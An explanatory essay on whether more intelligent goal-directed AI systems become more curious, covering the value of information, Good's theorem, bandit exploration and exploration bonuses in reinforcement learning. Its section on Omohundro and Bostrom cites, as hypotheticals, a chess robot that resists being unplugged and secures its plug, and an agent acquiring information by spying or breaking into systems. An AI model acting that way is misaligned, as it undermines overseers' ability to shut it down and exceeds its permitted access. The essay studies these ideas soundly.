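# Does curiosity grow with intelligence? Information-seeking in goal-directed systems

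## What it means for a system to be curious, and the three claims at issue

Curiosity is the inclination to find things out. Psychologists have run experiments on it in people and animals since the 1950s, and computer scientists have written versions of it into learning programs for decades. A newer argument is about whether a future AI much more intelligent than people would be curious simply because it was intelligent. Some people expect it would be and find that reassuring. Others think it would gather a great deal of information without caring about any of it. Intelligence here means how well a system predicts and steers events across many kinds of task.

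### Goals, beliefs and reward

The argument is about goal-directed systems, which choose actions based on the results they expect. A person planning a journey is one, and so is a chess program within its game. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and researchers have tried to measure it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) builds on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that supposing it pursues some goal helps predict what it will do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than random choice and 1 if it achieves all that it could. For example, an agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not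 build the best tower, but it still scores 1 if it does its best with the measurements it can make. Goal-directedness and intelligence are therefore different quantities, and a change in behaviour that seems to come from one may come from the other.

A system that chooses actions by their expected results needs beliefs about the world and a way to revise them. For example, a homeowner whose boiler has stopped might think there is a 70% chance that the valve failed and a 30% chance that the pump did. She can afford only one new part today, and she values a warm house tonight at 100 and a cold one at 0. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Buying the valve has an expected utility of 70 and buying the pump 30, so she should buy the valve.

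But the manual describes a test. Switch the boiler on and listen: it rattles in 80% of pump failures and in 10% of valve failures. She tries it and hears a rattle. Probability updating, by Bayes' rule, multiplies the old probability of each fault by the chance that this fault would produce a rattle, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(\text{pump} \mid \text{rattle}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

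Now she should buy the pump. The test was worth running even before she knew the result. If she plans to buy whichever part the result favours, she can expect to get the right one 87% of the time, compared with 70% without the test. The difference, 17 units of utility, is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after an observation instead of before it.

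Most AI systems are not given explicit probabilities and utilities like these. Many learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and training adjusts the program so that it more often does what led to high totals. The program must choose between exploration, which is trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which is using the best option known so far. The textbook case is a row of levers that give rewards at different unknown rates, with too little time to pull them all. The program should use early pulls to learn how the levers differ and later pulls on the best lever it has found. How long it should keep looking depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts the consequences of its choices. If it finds a better lever with a thousand pulls left, it can use that lever for most of them, but it can't use anything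 it learns from the last pull.

Engineers can also give a program an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting novel, uncertain or informative states, on top of the reward for the task itself. Or they can use meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. The agent may then explore without a bonus, if learning about each new task helps it score well on that task.

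### Seeking information and valuing it

A homeowner reads a boiler manual that she finds dull because she is cold, and she stops when the heating comes back on. Her neighbour reads about dinosaurs most evenings, though he will never use what he learns. Someone who only saw them reading from across the street could not tell that their reasons were different.

Both are engaged in information-seeking, which is behaviour that gathers information, whatever the motive. Hers is instrumental because she expects the information to serve some other goal. His comes from a curiosity drive, a disposition to value novelty or knowledge for its own sake. She would therefore stop reading the manual if a plumber arrived, while he would keep reading about stegosaurs even if told that nobody would ever ask him about them.

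Psychologists draw much the same distinction, but disagree about which kinds of information-seeking to call "curiosity". *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* contrasts a post about an accident on the reader's route to work with one about a celebrity's love life. *Metacognition of curiosity* reserves the word for the desire for information with no direct tangible benefit, like the celebrity post. *Boredom and curiosity* applies it to both kinds, and calls curiosity instrumental when the information can lead to a reward on a short timescale. Under that definition, seeking information that brings a reward in twenty years is non-instrumental, although a planner with a long enough horizon would seek it purely for that reward.

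Machine learning researchers usually distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction. The survey adds that a motive can arise inside the agent and still be extrinsic if the agent is pursuing an outcome in its environment.

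Some researchers doubt that an exploration bonus amounts to curiosity. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that people who become curious want to reach a different situation that will satisfy them. The reader of a detective story wants to get to the last chapter, not reread the murder. A bonus for surprising states doesn't distinguish what arouses curiosity from what would satisfy it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison to human curiosity, but a program that collects such a bonus still pursues novelty regardless of its use, and that is enough for a drive in the sense above.

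In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, separates the useful behaviours of curiosity from the drive by which evolution produced them in humans, and both of these from curiosity as something people care about for its own sake. A person can feel a pull without valuing it, as someone drawn to celebrity gossip might. For most purposes, "drive" can cover both the pull and the valuing, but the two must be distinguished when asking whether a mind able to redesign itself would keep the drive it started with.

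Because a machine cannot be trusted to report whether it has a drive, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a behavioural test. The experimenter offers the agent actions of similar value for its task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one, then disables the internal signal thought to produce that preference and checks whether the preference disappears. The paper calls its tests a starting point, and this one has a gap. An agent with a long horizon and no drive would also pick the more informative of two equally useful actions, because the information might be useful later. The test isolates a drive only if "similar value" already includes every future use of what the agent learns, and no experimenter can fully guarantee that.

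### Three claims that people run together

"Intelligent systems will be curious" can mean any of these:

1. Emergence: a system that is capable enough at pursuing goals will seek information.
2. Drive: such a system will come to value information for its own sake.
3. Scaling: the more intelligent the system, the more curious it will be.

The homeowner seeks information competently without ever coming to like boilers, which shows that the emergence claim does not imply the drive claim. An argument that begins with "an AI has to investigate the world to get anything done" and ends with "so it will delight in discovery" has switched from the emergence claim to the drive claim.

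The scaling claim is also separate. A system might acquire a drive at a modest level of ability and keep it at the same strength from then on. The drive claim would then be true, but the scaling claim would be false if read as being about the drive. Systems might also seek more information as they grow more able because they find more uses for it, without any of them valuing it for its own sake.

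Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who pioneered artificial curiosity, told The Hindu in 2017 that AIs smarter than humans would be very interested in them as long as the AIs did not understand life and civilisation (*AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that an AI trying to understand the universe must be curious and would find humanity more interesting than rocks. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky accept the emergence claim but deny the drive claim in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If intelligence brought a love of knowledge that extended to human beings, a very powerful AI would have its own reason to keep people around. Otherwise, people's safety has to depend on something else.

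### Four ways of being more curious

Even the scaling claim is ambiguous, because "more curious" has at least four readings. A system may explore more, spending a larger share of its time or actions on finding things out. It may explore more efficiently, learning more from each action. It may explore a wider range of subjects. Or it may have a stronger motive to explore, and give up more of its other goals for knowledge it has no use for.

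The amount of exploration can fall as its efficiency rises. Suppose that one component in a chain of 64 is broken. Checking them one at a time may take 63 tests, whereas a technician who can test half of the remaining components at once needs 6. Amayuelas and colleagues describe two agents studying a new material that differ in a similar way. One generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other keeps a few competing hypotheses, predicts the outcome of each possible experiment under each of them, and runs the experiment it expects to learn the most from. An observer who counted hypotheses or experiments could easily rate the first agent as more curious. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second curious, provided it also carries forward what it learns.

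Breadth is separate from both. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* recounts how the psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished diversive exploration, which starts from boredom and looks for novelty, from specific exploration, which tries to resolve a particular uncertainty or conflict. An entomologist who has studied one family of beetles for forty years explores a great deal within a narrow subject, while someone who flicks between television channels covers more subjects in an hour but learns almost nothing about any of them.

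Yudkowsky and Soares describe a thought experiment in which a mind explores without curiosity as a motive. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and cannot calculate the recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further gains became negligible, it would stop exploring and eat the best cheesecake it had found until the end of time. It would have explored more than humanity ever has, without any fondness for novelty. The thought experiment establishes only that this combination is possible. How likely it is depends on how real minds acquire their motives.

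Measures of curiosity in people can also agree only weakly, even when both rely on self-report. *Curiosity for information predicts wellbeing* (title shortened) compared participants' scores on a standard curiosity questionnaire with their ratings of how much they wanted various pieces of information. For information about themselves, the correlation was 0.25 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), so the two measures shared about 6% of their variation. For information about other people, it was 0.13, too small for the study to distinguish from zero. A study that finds "curiosity" rising with intelligence may therefore have found a relationship that holds for one measure of curiosity but not for another.

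### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capability is what it can do when asked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensity as what a system tends to do. The two can differ, as when drivers who can read a map don't look at one until they are lost.

Capabilities and propensities call for different mathematical models. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success on a task rises with the system's ability relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers it. With a propensity, either too much or too little can cause failure. The newer model therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound, and success is most likely when the system's propensity falls between them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applied this model to four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of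 giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among AI systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance.

Exploration was not one of the four, but it seems to follow the same pattern. A repairer can replace the wrong part because he ran no tests, or leave the house cold because he never stops testing. If so, there is no general reason to expect the best-performing systems to explore the most. They would explore as much as suits the task, and that amount may rise or fall as the tasks change.

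All three claims concern propensity, since they are about what systems will do or value without being told to. An experiment that instructs an AI to explore and then scores the result measures capability, and scores could rise across successive models even if what those models do unprompted stayed the same. Instructions also complicate the measurement of propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 on a given tendency. To the extent that such prompts work, a measured level of curiosity depends on both the model and its instructions, so a fair comparison of two models requires giving them the same instructions.

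## Why pursuing almost any goal makes some information worth seeking

The homeowner with the broken boiler listened for a rattle because whether she heard one would determine which part she bought. Any agent that chooses actions by their expected results can work out in the same way what a piece of information is worth before seeking it. That value depends on what the agent wants and what it could do with the information.

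### What an observation is worth

Let $a$ stand for an action, $U(a)$ for the utility it turns out to bring, and $s$ for a signal that the agent might observe before acting. The value of information is then

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The term before the minus sign is the expected utility of an agent that observes a signal before acting. For each possible signal, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given that signal, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each signal. The term after the minus sign is the expected utility of the best action for an agent that must choose without observing the signal.

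Suppose a prospector can take a job that pays 60 or dig a claim that holds either 100 in gold or nothing, with equal chance. Without more information she takes the job, since digging pays only 50 on average. Now suppose a surveyor offers to tell her for certain whether the gold is there. Half the time he will report gold, and she will dig and get 100. The other half she will take the job and get 60. That averages 80, which is 20 more than the job alone, so the survey is worth 20 to her.

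Most surveys are less reliable. If this one is right 80% of the time, a favourable report raises the chance of gold to 80%, which makes digging worth 80. After an unfavourable report, she takes the job, which pays 60. The average is 70, 10 more than she would get without the survey, so the survey is worth 10. If it is right only 60% of the time, digging after a favourable report is worth 60, the same as the job. The survey is then worth nothing to her, because she does just as well by taking the job whatever it reports, even though she would still learn something about the gold from it.

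The value of the same information can also change while the claim stays the same. If the job paid 95, a perfect survey would be worth only 2.5, because she would lose little by taking the job without it. If the job paid 10, she would dig, and the survey would be worth 5. The survey is worth most, 25, when the job pays 50 and she has no reason to prefer either option. An agent that seeks information because it is useful should therefore be most curious when a decision is close and a lot is at stake.

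Facts can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Two surveys that are each 60% accurate, with independent errors, are worthless alone, but if both report gold, the chance of gold rises to about 69% and she should dig. The pair is worth 2.4. An agent that evaluates its questions one at a time can miss this, and a better planner will sometimes collect facts that are useless until it can combine them with others.

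### Why a free answer can't hurt a lone decision-maker

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should estimate a horse's chances from everything he knows about the race, rather than only from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good answered ten years later by considering what the bettor would do with each probability. Good proved that a coherent agent always expects to do at least as well if it makes a free observation before acting.

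The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the action that the agent would choose without looking. It can still choose $a^*$ after looking, so for every signal $s$

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid s] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U(a^*)\mid s]$$

Averaging both sides over the signals turns the left side into the expected utility of looking first. The right side becomes $\mathbb{E}[U(a^*)]$, the expected utility of choosing now, because the average of a Bayesian agent's possible future expectations equals its current expectation. Looking first therefore can't have lower expected utility than choosing now, and the two are equal only if one action is best, or tied for best, whatever the agent sees. For the prospector with the 60% survey, that action was taking the job.

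Several people had found versions of this before Good. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, concluded in a two-page note that the gain from learning a fact must be positive unless the fact is irrelevant. The note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), stayed unpublished for sixty years. In 1931 Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had visited Cambridge in 1929–30, published two related arguments about repeated bets. The result also holds under somewhat weaker assumptions. Good assumed that the agent is certain of its evidence, as when the homeowner either hears the rattle or doesn't. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to evidence that only shifts the agent's confidence, such as a noise through a closed door that might have been a rattle.

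An example from Hosiasson shows what "irrelevant" means here. A card from an ordinary pack lies face down on a table. It has a 3 in 13 chance, about 23%, of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). But there is a mark on its back, and only 1 in 5 of the marked cards are court cards. Suppose someone sells a ticket that pays 100 if the card is a court card. At a price of 22, noticing the mark turns a good purchase into a bad one. At a price of 10, the mark changes the probability by just as much, but the ticket is a bargain either way. Evidence can be relevant to a belief but irrelevant to every decision the agent faces, in which case it has no value in Good's sense.

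Agents with different goals can rank the same sources of information differently. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one source is at least as good as another for every possible goal only if adding noise to the better source could reproduce the worse one. For instance, if the verdict of the 80% survey is reversed at random a third of the time, the result is right 60% of the time, so nobody has a reason to prefer the 60% survey, whatever they want. But no amount of noise will turn a gold survey into a weather forecast. Hosiasson imagined a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on a Sunday, a trip that is worthwhile only if the weather is fine. The photographer wants the forecast and the prospector wants the survey, so no ranking of the two holds for both of them.

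### When the same choice comes round again

The prospector got her information by asking, but an agent can often learn about an option only by trying it. It then gives up whatever it would have gained from the familiar option.

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each round. One lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives either 1 every round or 0 every round, with equal chance, and a single pull reveals which. Trying the uncertain lever lowers the agent's expected reward this round from 0.6 to 0.5. But it raises the expected reward in each later round by 0.2, because the agent has a 50% chance of getting 1 instead of 0.6 and can otherwise return to the first lever. Trying it isn't worthwhile with only one round left. With two rounds left, it raises the expected total from 1.2 to 1.3, and with a hundred, from 60 to 79.7.

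Some agents have no last round but care less about later ones. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before ($\delta$ is the discount factor), the later gains from trying add up to $0.2\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. These gains exceed the loss of 0.1 whenever $\delta$ is above 1/3, so trying is better for any agent that values a reward next round at more than a third of the same reward now.

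The agent makes only one trial, however far ahead it looks. A longer horizon makes knowing about the lever more valuable but doesn't change the amount of exploration, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the agent's time.

With many levers the calculation gets harder, because the agent has to decide which to try first and when to give up on each. John Gittins, a British statistician, found in the 1970s that in a large class of such problems the agent can score each lever separately and always pull the one with the highest score. A lever's score, its Gittins index, is the steady payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between accepting that payment forever and trying the lever with the right to fall back on the payment later. Call the payment $\lambda$. Accepting it forever is worth $\lambda/(1-\delta)$. Trying the unknown lever gives an even chance of 1 forever or of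 nothing this round and $\lambda$ from then on. Setting the two equal and multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives

$$\lambda = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\delta\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2-\delta}$$

At $\delta = 1/3$ the index is 0.6, which matches the threshold above. At $\delta = 0.9$ it is about 0.91, so a patient agent would turn down a certain 0.9 a round to try a lever with an average payoff of 0.5, even with no reward for exploring. The additional 0.41 comes entirely from the agent's freedom to keep the lever if it is good and drop it if it isn't.

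Gittins's rule is optimal only if the discount factor is constant, each lever can change only when the agent pulls it, and pulling one lever gives the agent no information about the others. Most real problems violate at least one of these conditions. For example, a driver who finds that one road is icy also learns something about the others.

A more general method, the Bayes-adaptive decision process, counts the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. The situation then includes both the state of the world, such as the position on a chess board, and the agent's current probabilities for how the world works. Each action may lead to several different observations, and each observation changes those probabilities by Bayes' rule. The agent plans through the resulting tree of possibilities and chooses the course with the highest expected total reward. It therefore explores when exploring leads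 to a higher expected total reward, even without a bonus for exploration.

Such a planner might instead face an unknown lever with noisy rewards. A good lever gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds, a bad one does so in 20%, and both give nothing otherwise. The average reward is still 0.5, but a single win now raises the chance that the lever is good only from 50% to 80%. Working backwards from the last round, the planner finds that the unknown lever is worth trying with four rounds left (an expected total of 2.452, against 2.4 for staying with the known lever) but not with three (1.796 against 1.8). If it starts with four rounds and loses the first, it returns to the known lever for the rest, and a good lever loses on its first pull 20% of the time. So an agent that reasons perfectly can abandon the better option without ever learning that it was better, because it expects further testing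 to reduce its total reward.

Exact planning of this kind soon requires too much computation. Two levers with two possible results each give four branches a round, and more than a million paths after ten rounds. Practical systems use approximations, such as adding a bonus for novelty.

### Omohundro and Bostrom on knowledge as a means

Two early writers on the motives of advanced AI built on reasoning like this. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Unlike a curiosity drive, such a drive can be purely instrumental. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading for this reason. He observed that people with very different aims all find it useful to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they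 have a drive to do so.

Omohundro (2008) stressed the importance of self-knowledge. A system that can alter its own software makes lasting changes. A good change helps it for as long as it runs, while a change that subtly alters its goals could spoil everything it does afterwards, judged by its current goals. It should therefore study itself closely before changing anything. Omohundro adds that systems without good models of themselves will be strongly motivated to create them through learning and study. As in the lever example, the information is valuable because it affects the gain or loss in each of many later rounds.

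Omohundro's early list included less about facts concerning the rest of the world. The basic resources in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) are space, time, free energy and matter, but not information. He later added a drive to acquire information, whether by trading, spying, breaking into other systems or building better sensors.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Better reasoning is one of these goals, and Bostrom expects agents to value "many kinds of information" for similar reasons. But he also gives reasons an agent might not seek some information. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of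 its own. Knowledge takes time to acquire and room to store. An agent might also have a final goal of not knowing certain things, or be better off in its dealings with others if it doesn't know them.

Both writers reason from what a goal-directed agent would do if it planned well, and neither reports an experiment. Their conclusions therefore apply to a real system only to the extent that it is such an agent. For such agents, Good's theorem gives Bostrom's version strong support, and most of the limits he places on it correspond to an assumption in the theorem's proof.

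### Exceptions to the theorem

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz says it is clearly false that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one, and examines the proof's assumptions, several of which could be at fault.

The most obvious is cost. If a survey is worth 10 to the prospector and its price is 12, she should turn it down. The theorem still holds, but whatever it takes to get the information must be subtracted from the information's value. This applies almost everywhere, even to what an agent already knows. Good treated consulting one's existing evidence as another observation, worth making if it takes negligible time and effort. For a system with an enormous memory and a deadline, the time isn't negligible. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests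 part of its own brain, because it has no more decisions to make that would justify the energy needed to maintain it.

Other agents create a different problem, because they can react to what someone knows. Suppose a seller owns a locked box that is equally likely to hold goods worth 100 to a buyer or nothing at all. The seller needs cash, so the same goods are worth only 80 to her. If neither has looked inside, the box is worth 50 on average to the buyer and 40 to her, and they can agree on a price of 45. Now suppose the seller looks inside for free while the buyer watches. She won't sell a full box for 45, so the buyer concludes that any box she offers at that price is empty, and he refuses. No other price works, because she would need at least 80 to sell a full box, and at that price she would also sell an empty one, so the box would still be worth only 50 to him on average. The seller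 keeps a box worth 40 to her on average, which leaves her 5 worse off than if she hadn't looked, even though looking was free.

The seller did worse because the buyer saw her look. If she had looked in secret, she could have kept a full box and sold an empty one for 45, for an average of 62.5. Good's proof assumes that the agent has the same options at the same payoffs whether or not it looks, and that assumption fails when the buyer is watching. Bostrom similarly notes that the usual models assume agents are not transparent to one another. An AI that others could inspect would more often be in the seller's position, where it would do better not to know some facts.

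The proof also requires an agent that maximises expected utility and trusts itself to go on doing so. Consider a cautious agent that, when it can't settle on one probability, judges each option by the worst probability it considers possible. A fair coin is hidden under a cup, and the agent can take 40 for certain or a bet that pays 100 on heads. It prefers the bet, which is worth 50. A ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions is hidden beside the coin. Someone offers to tell the agent whether the two match, counting heads with red and tails with black as matches. Heads would then be as likely as red was if they match, or as black was if they don't, and either probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. After either answer, the agent would therefore value the bet at 0 and take the 40. Because it foresees giving up a bet it now values at 50, it would pay up to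 10 not to hear the answer.

Omohundro and Bostrom differ on whether advanced AI systems would be like this. Omohundro argues that others can exploit an agent that violates expected utility theory. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles, and the cautious agent could likewise end up paying someone to keep quiet about the coin. He thinks a system able to redesign itself would remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Bostrom replies in effect that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or simply refuses to bet, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom seems right on this narrow point, since exploitation gives an agent a reason to be coherent only where exploiters are likely. That makes it harder to say in advance which systems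 the theorem covers.

Finally, an agent may care about its own beliefs. Someone at risk of an untreatable disease might refuse a free test because the result couldn't change what she does and a bad one would be hard to live with. Good's formula gives the test a value of zero, since it counts only what she does afterwards. Including her dread in the outcome makes the value negative. A fan who avoids hearing the score before watching a match makes the same sort of choice.

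The formula also leaves out what the neighbour who reads about dinosaurs every evening gains just from knowing about them. Bostrom lists the assumption that knowledge has no final value among the standard model's idealisations. Good's theorem therefore can't support the claim that capable systems come to love knowledge for its own sake. It shows that agents who don't value knowledge in this way would still seek information.

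### Which facts an agent has reason to learn

*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* (Castelfranchi, 2016) treats knowledge as a resource whose value derives from the value of the goals it serves. This view supports the emergence claim only for facts that bear on a decision the agent expects to face, are easy enough to get, and do no harm to have.

For some agents, no information is worth seeking. An agent in a short corridor with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right does best by always walking left, and no observation would change that, however intelligent it was. But a simple goal can also lead to endless inquiry. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it checks whether it miscounted, and then whether the check was right. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if nothing else it could do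 has a higher expected utility, it will go on testing indefinitely and acquire more resources to test with, while learning about little besides its paperclips.

One objection is that a calculating agent would miss discoveries whose use nobody could have foreseen. For example, a curious person might dig up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a mind without curiosity could review such cases and work out what kinds of things tend to be worth investigating. It might then investigate strange noises in the bathroom every time but discoloured ground only when digging is easy, and adjust the policy as results came in. The formula applies to this kind of policy as well as to a single decision to investigate.

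The reply is sound but limited. It shows that a purely instrumental agent would pursue a wider range of facts, perhaps a much wider one, and would be harder to tell from a curious agent. But it assumes that the agent has enough past cases to learn from and enough resources to do the calculation. Even then, how much the agent digs in odd patches of ground depends on what such patches have yielded, and it will stop if they no longer yield anything.

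The same would hold for its interest in people. Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged. The robot would have good reason to study anyone who could reach the plug. Once it had made sure that nobody could unplug it, it would have no such reason to keep studying them unless they could teach it something about chess.

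## Why curiosity is often built in as a drive of its own

Engineers often give learning programs a separate drive to seek novelty. A perfect planner wouldn't need one, because it would explore exactly as much as its goals required, but perfect planning takes far too much computation. The substitute that takes the least computation is trying things at random, which rarely works when rewards are rare.

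### Why perfect planning and random trial both fail

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines a Bayes-adaptive planner's situation as its current state together with its entire history, because its beliefs depend on everything it has seen. A chess program can analyse a position once and reuse the result when a different order of moves leads to it, but a planner that is still learning how its world works can seldom reuse results this way, because it may have learned different things on each route. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations after each, there are 40 outcomes per step and about $10^{32}$ histories after twenty steps, far too many for any computer to check.

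Random trial needs no computation, but it takes too many tries. Imagine a reward at the end of a chain of $n$ correct moves, with $k$ moves to choose from at each point. Any wrong move sends the agent back to the start. A random sequence succeeds with probability $1/k^n$, so the average number of tries before the first reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{tries}] = k^n$$

With two moves to choose from at each step, that is 1,024 tries for a chain of 10, about a million for a chain of 20 and about $10^{15}$ for a chain of 50. The agent doesn't improve along the way either, because every try scores zero until it finds the reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

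An agent that always returned to the furthest point it had reached and tried a new move there would need at most 21 tries for the chain of 20, because each failure permanently rules out one move. The task's reward gives it no reason to return there, since the reward is the same at every point before the end, but an exploration bonus does. Lidayan and colleagues describe such bonuses as corrections that restore some of the value of information that common learning algorithms leave out of their estimates.

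### How the main bonuses work

The methods below differ in how they measure novelty, and so in the bonus $i_t$ that they pay at each step.

The simplest method counts visits. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, the bonus is

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works in a small maze, but the screen of a video game rarely repeats exactly, so nearly every count would be one. Pseudo-counts get round this with a model that estimates how probable each screen is. If seeing a screen once more raises its estimated probability from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the model is behaving as though it had already seen that screen

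$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

times. A screen that goes from 2% to 3% counts as seen about twice, even if the agent has only seen others like it.

A second method rewards surprise. The agent learns to predict its next observation, and the bonus is the squared distance between the prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and what it actually observes:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

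Schmidhuber used prediction error in this way in 1991. As the agent gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so the agent does better by moving on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the future with an arbitrary puzzle. One neural network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation $x$ into a list of meaningless numbers $f(x)$. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations that the agent meets. The bonus is the predictor's error:

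$$i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

To check that prediction error measures novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new ones. They acknowledge that a powerful enough optimiser might find a predictor that matches the target on every possible input. The bonus would then disappear even in places the agent had never visited. Ordinary training didn't produce such a predictor in their test, but this kind of drive evidently relies on the learner being imperfect.

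Information gain is a more principled measure. The agent assigns probabilities $p$ to its hypotheses about the world, and entropy measures how uncertain they leave it:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad i_t = H(p_t) - H(p_{t+1})$$

For the homeowner with the broken boiler, whose probabilities were 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Listening for a rattle reduces it to 0.53 bits on average, an information gain of 0.35 bits. The gain would be the same if she couldn't afford either part, although the test would then be useless to her. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore has a curiosity drive, unlike one that calculates the value of information.

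Schmidhuber's other early proposal was to reward learning progress, the amount by which the prediction error falls when the model learns from a new experience:

$$i_t = \text{error}_{\text{before}} - \text{error}_{\text{after}}$$

A child makes no progress by practising sums she can already do or by trying to predict lottery numbers. This bonus rewards the tasks between these extremes, where she is improving. Burda and colleagues object that such measures tend to need a lot of computation, which makes them hard to use at large scale.

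### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years the standard test of these methods was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple for keys and treasure. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Before 2018, the best programs found about half the rooms unless they had human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues' best agent, which learned from the game's score and their bonus, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed it. To their knowledge, it was the first program to beat the average human without either kind of help.

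Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. They also scored up to 6,700 points, because an agent has to pick up a key to open a door and see what is behind it. But their scores weren't consistently high, since they had no reason to keep collecting points once that became repetitive. These agents found more rooms when training counted future bonuses beyond the end of a game. Otherwise a risky jump towards an unexplored room looked worse than it was, because "game over" was treated as the end of all discovery when it only meant losing the time needed to get back.

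A follow-up soon qualified these results, which are now mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses in the same, stronger learning program. Programs with a bonus reliably reached 2,500 points, while a program without one, which usually took its best known move and occasionally a random one, did poorly. The older pseudo-counts reached 5,000 within 200 million frames and matched the newer methods. The comparison was somewhat unfair to random network distillation, because it left out other techniques that had mattered to the original result, and Burda and colleagues had run most of their experiments for nearly two billion frames. Still, every method did better than its inventors had reported, mostly because of the stronger program, which suggests that much of an apparent improvement in curiosity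 can come from the rest of the agent.

### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of rewarding an agent for prediction error is that it may never stop watching a television showing static. The same problem arises with a fair coin. If tails is scored 0 and heads 1, even a perfect model can do no better than predict 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, and the agent keeps collecting that reward however much it learns.

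*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding such a television to a virtual maze. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently. According to the study, this can happen even when the world isn't random, because an agent with a poor model, or one that sees only part of the scene, will fail to predict events that a better agent could. A more capable learner should therefore be distracted by fewer things, but true randomness would still distract it.

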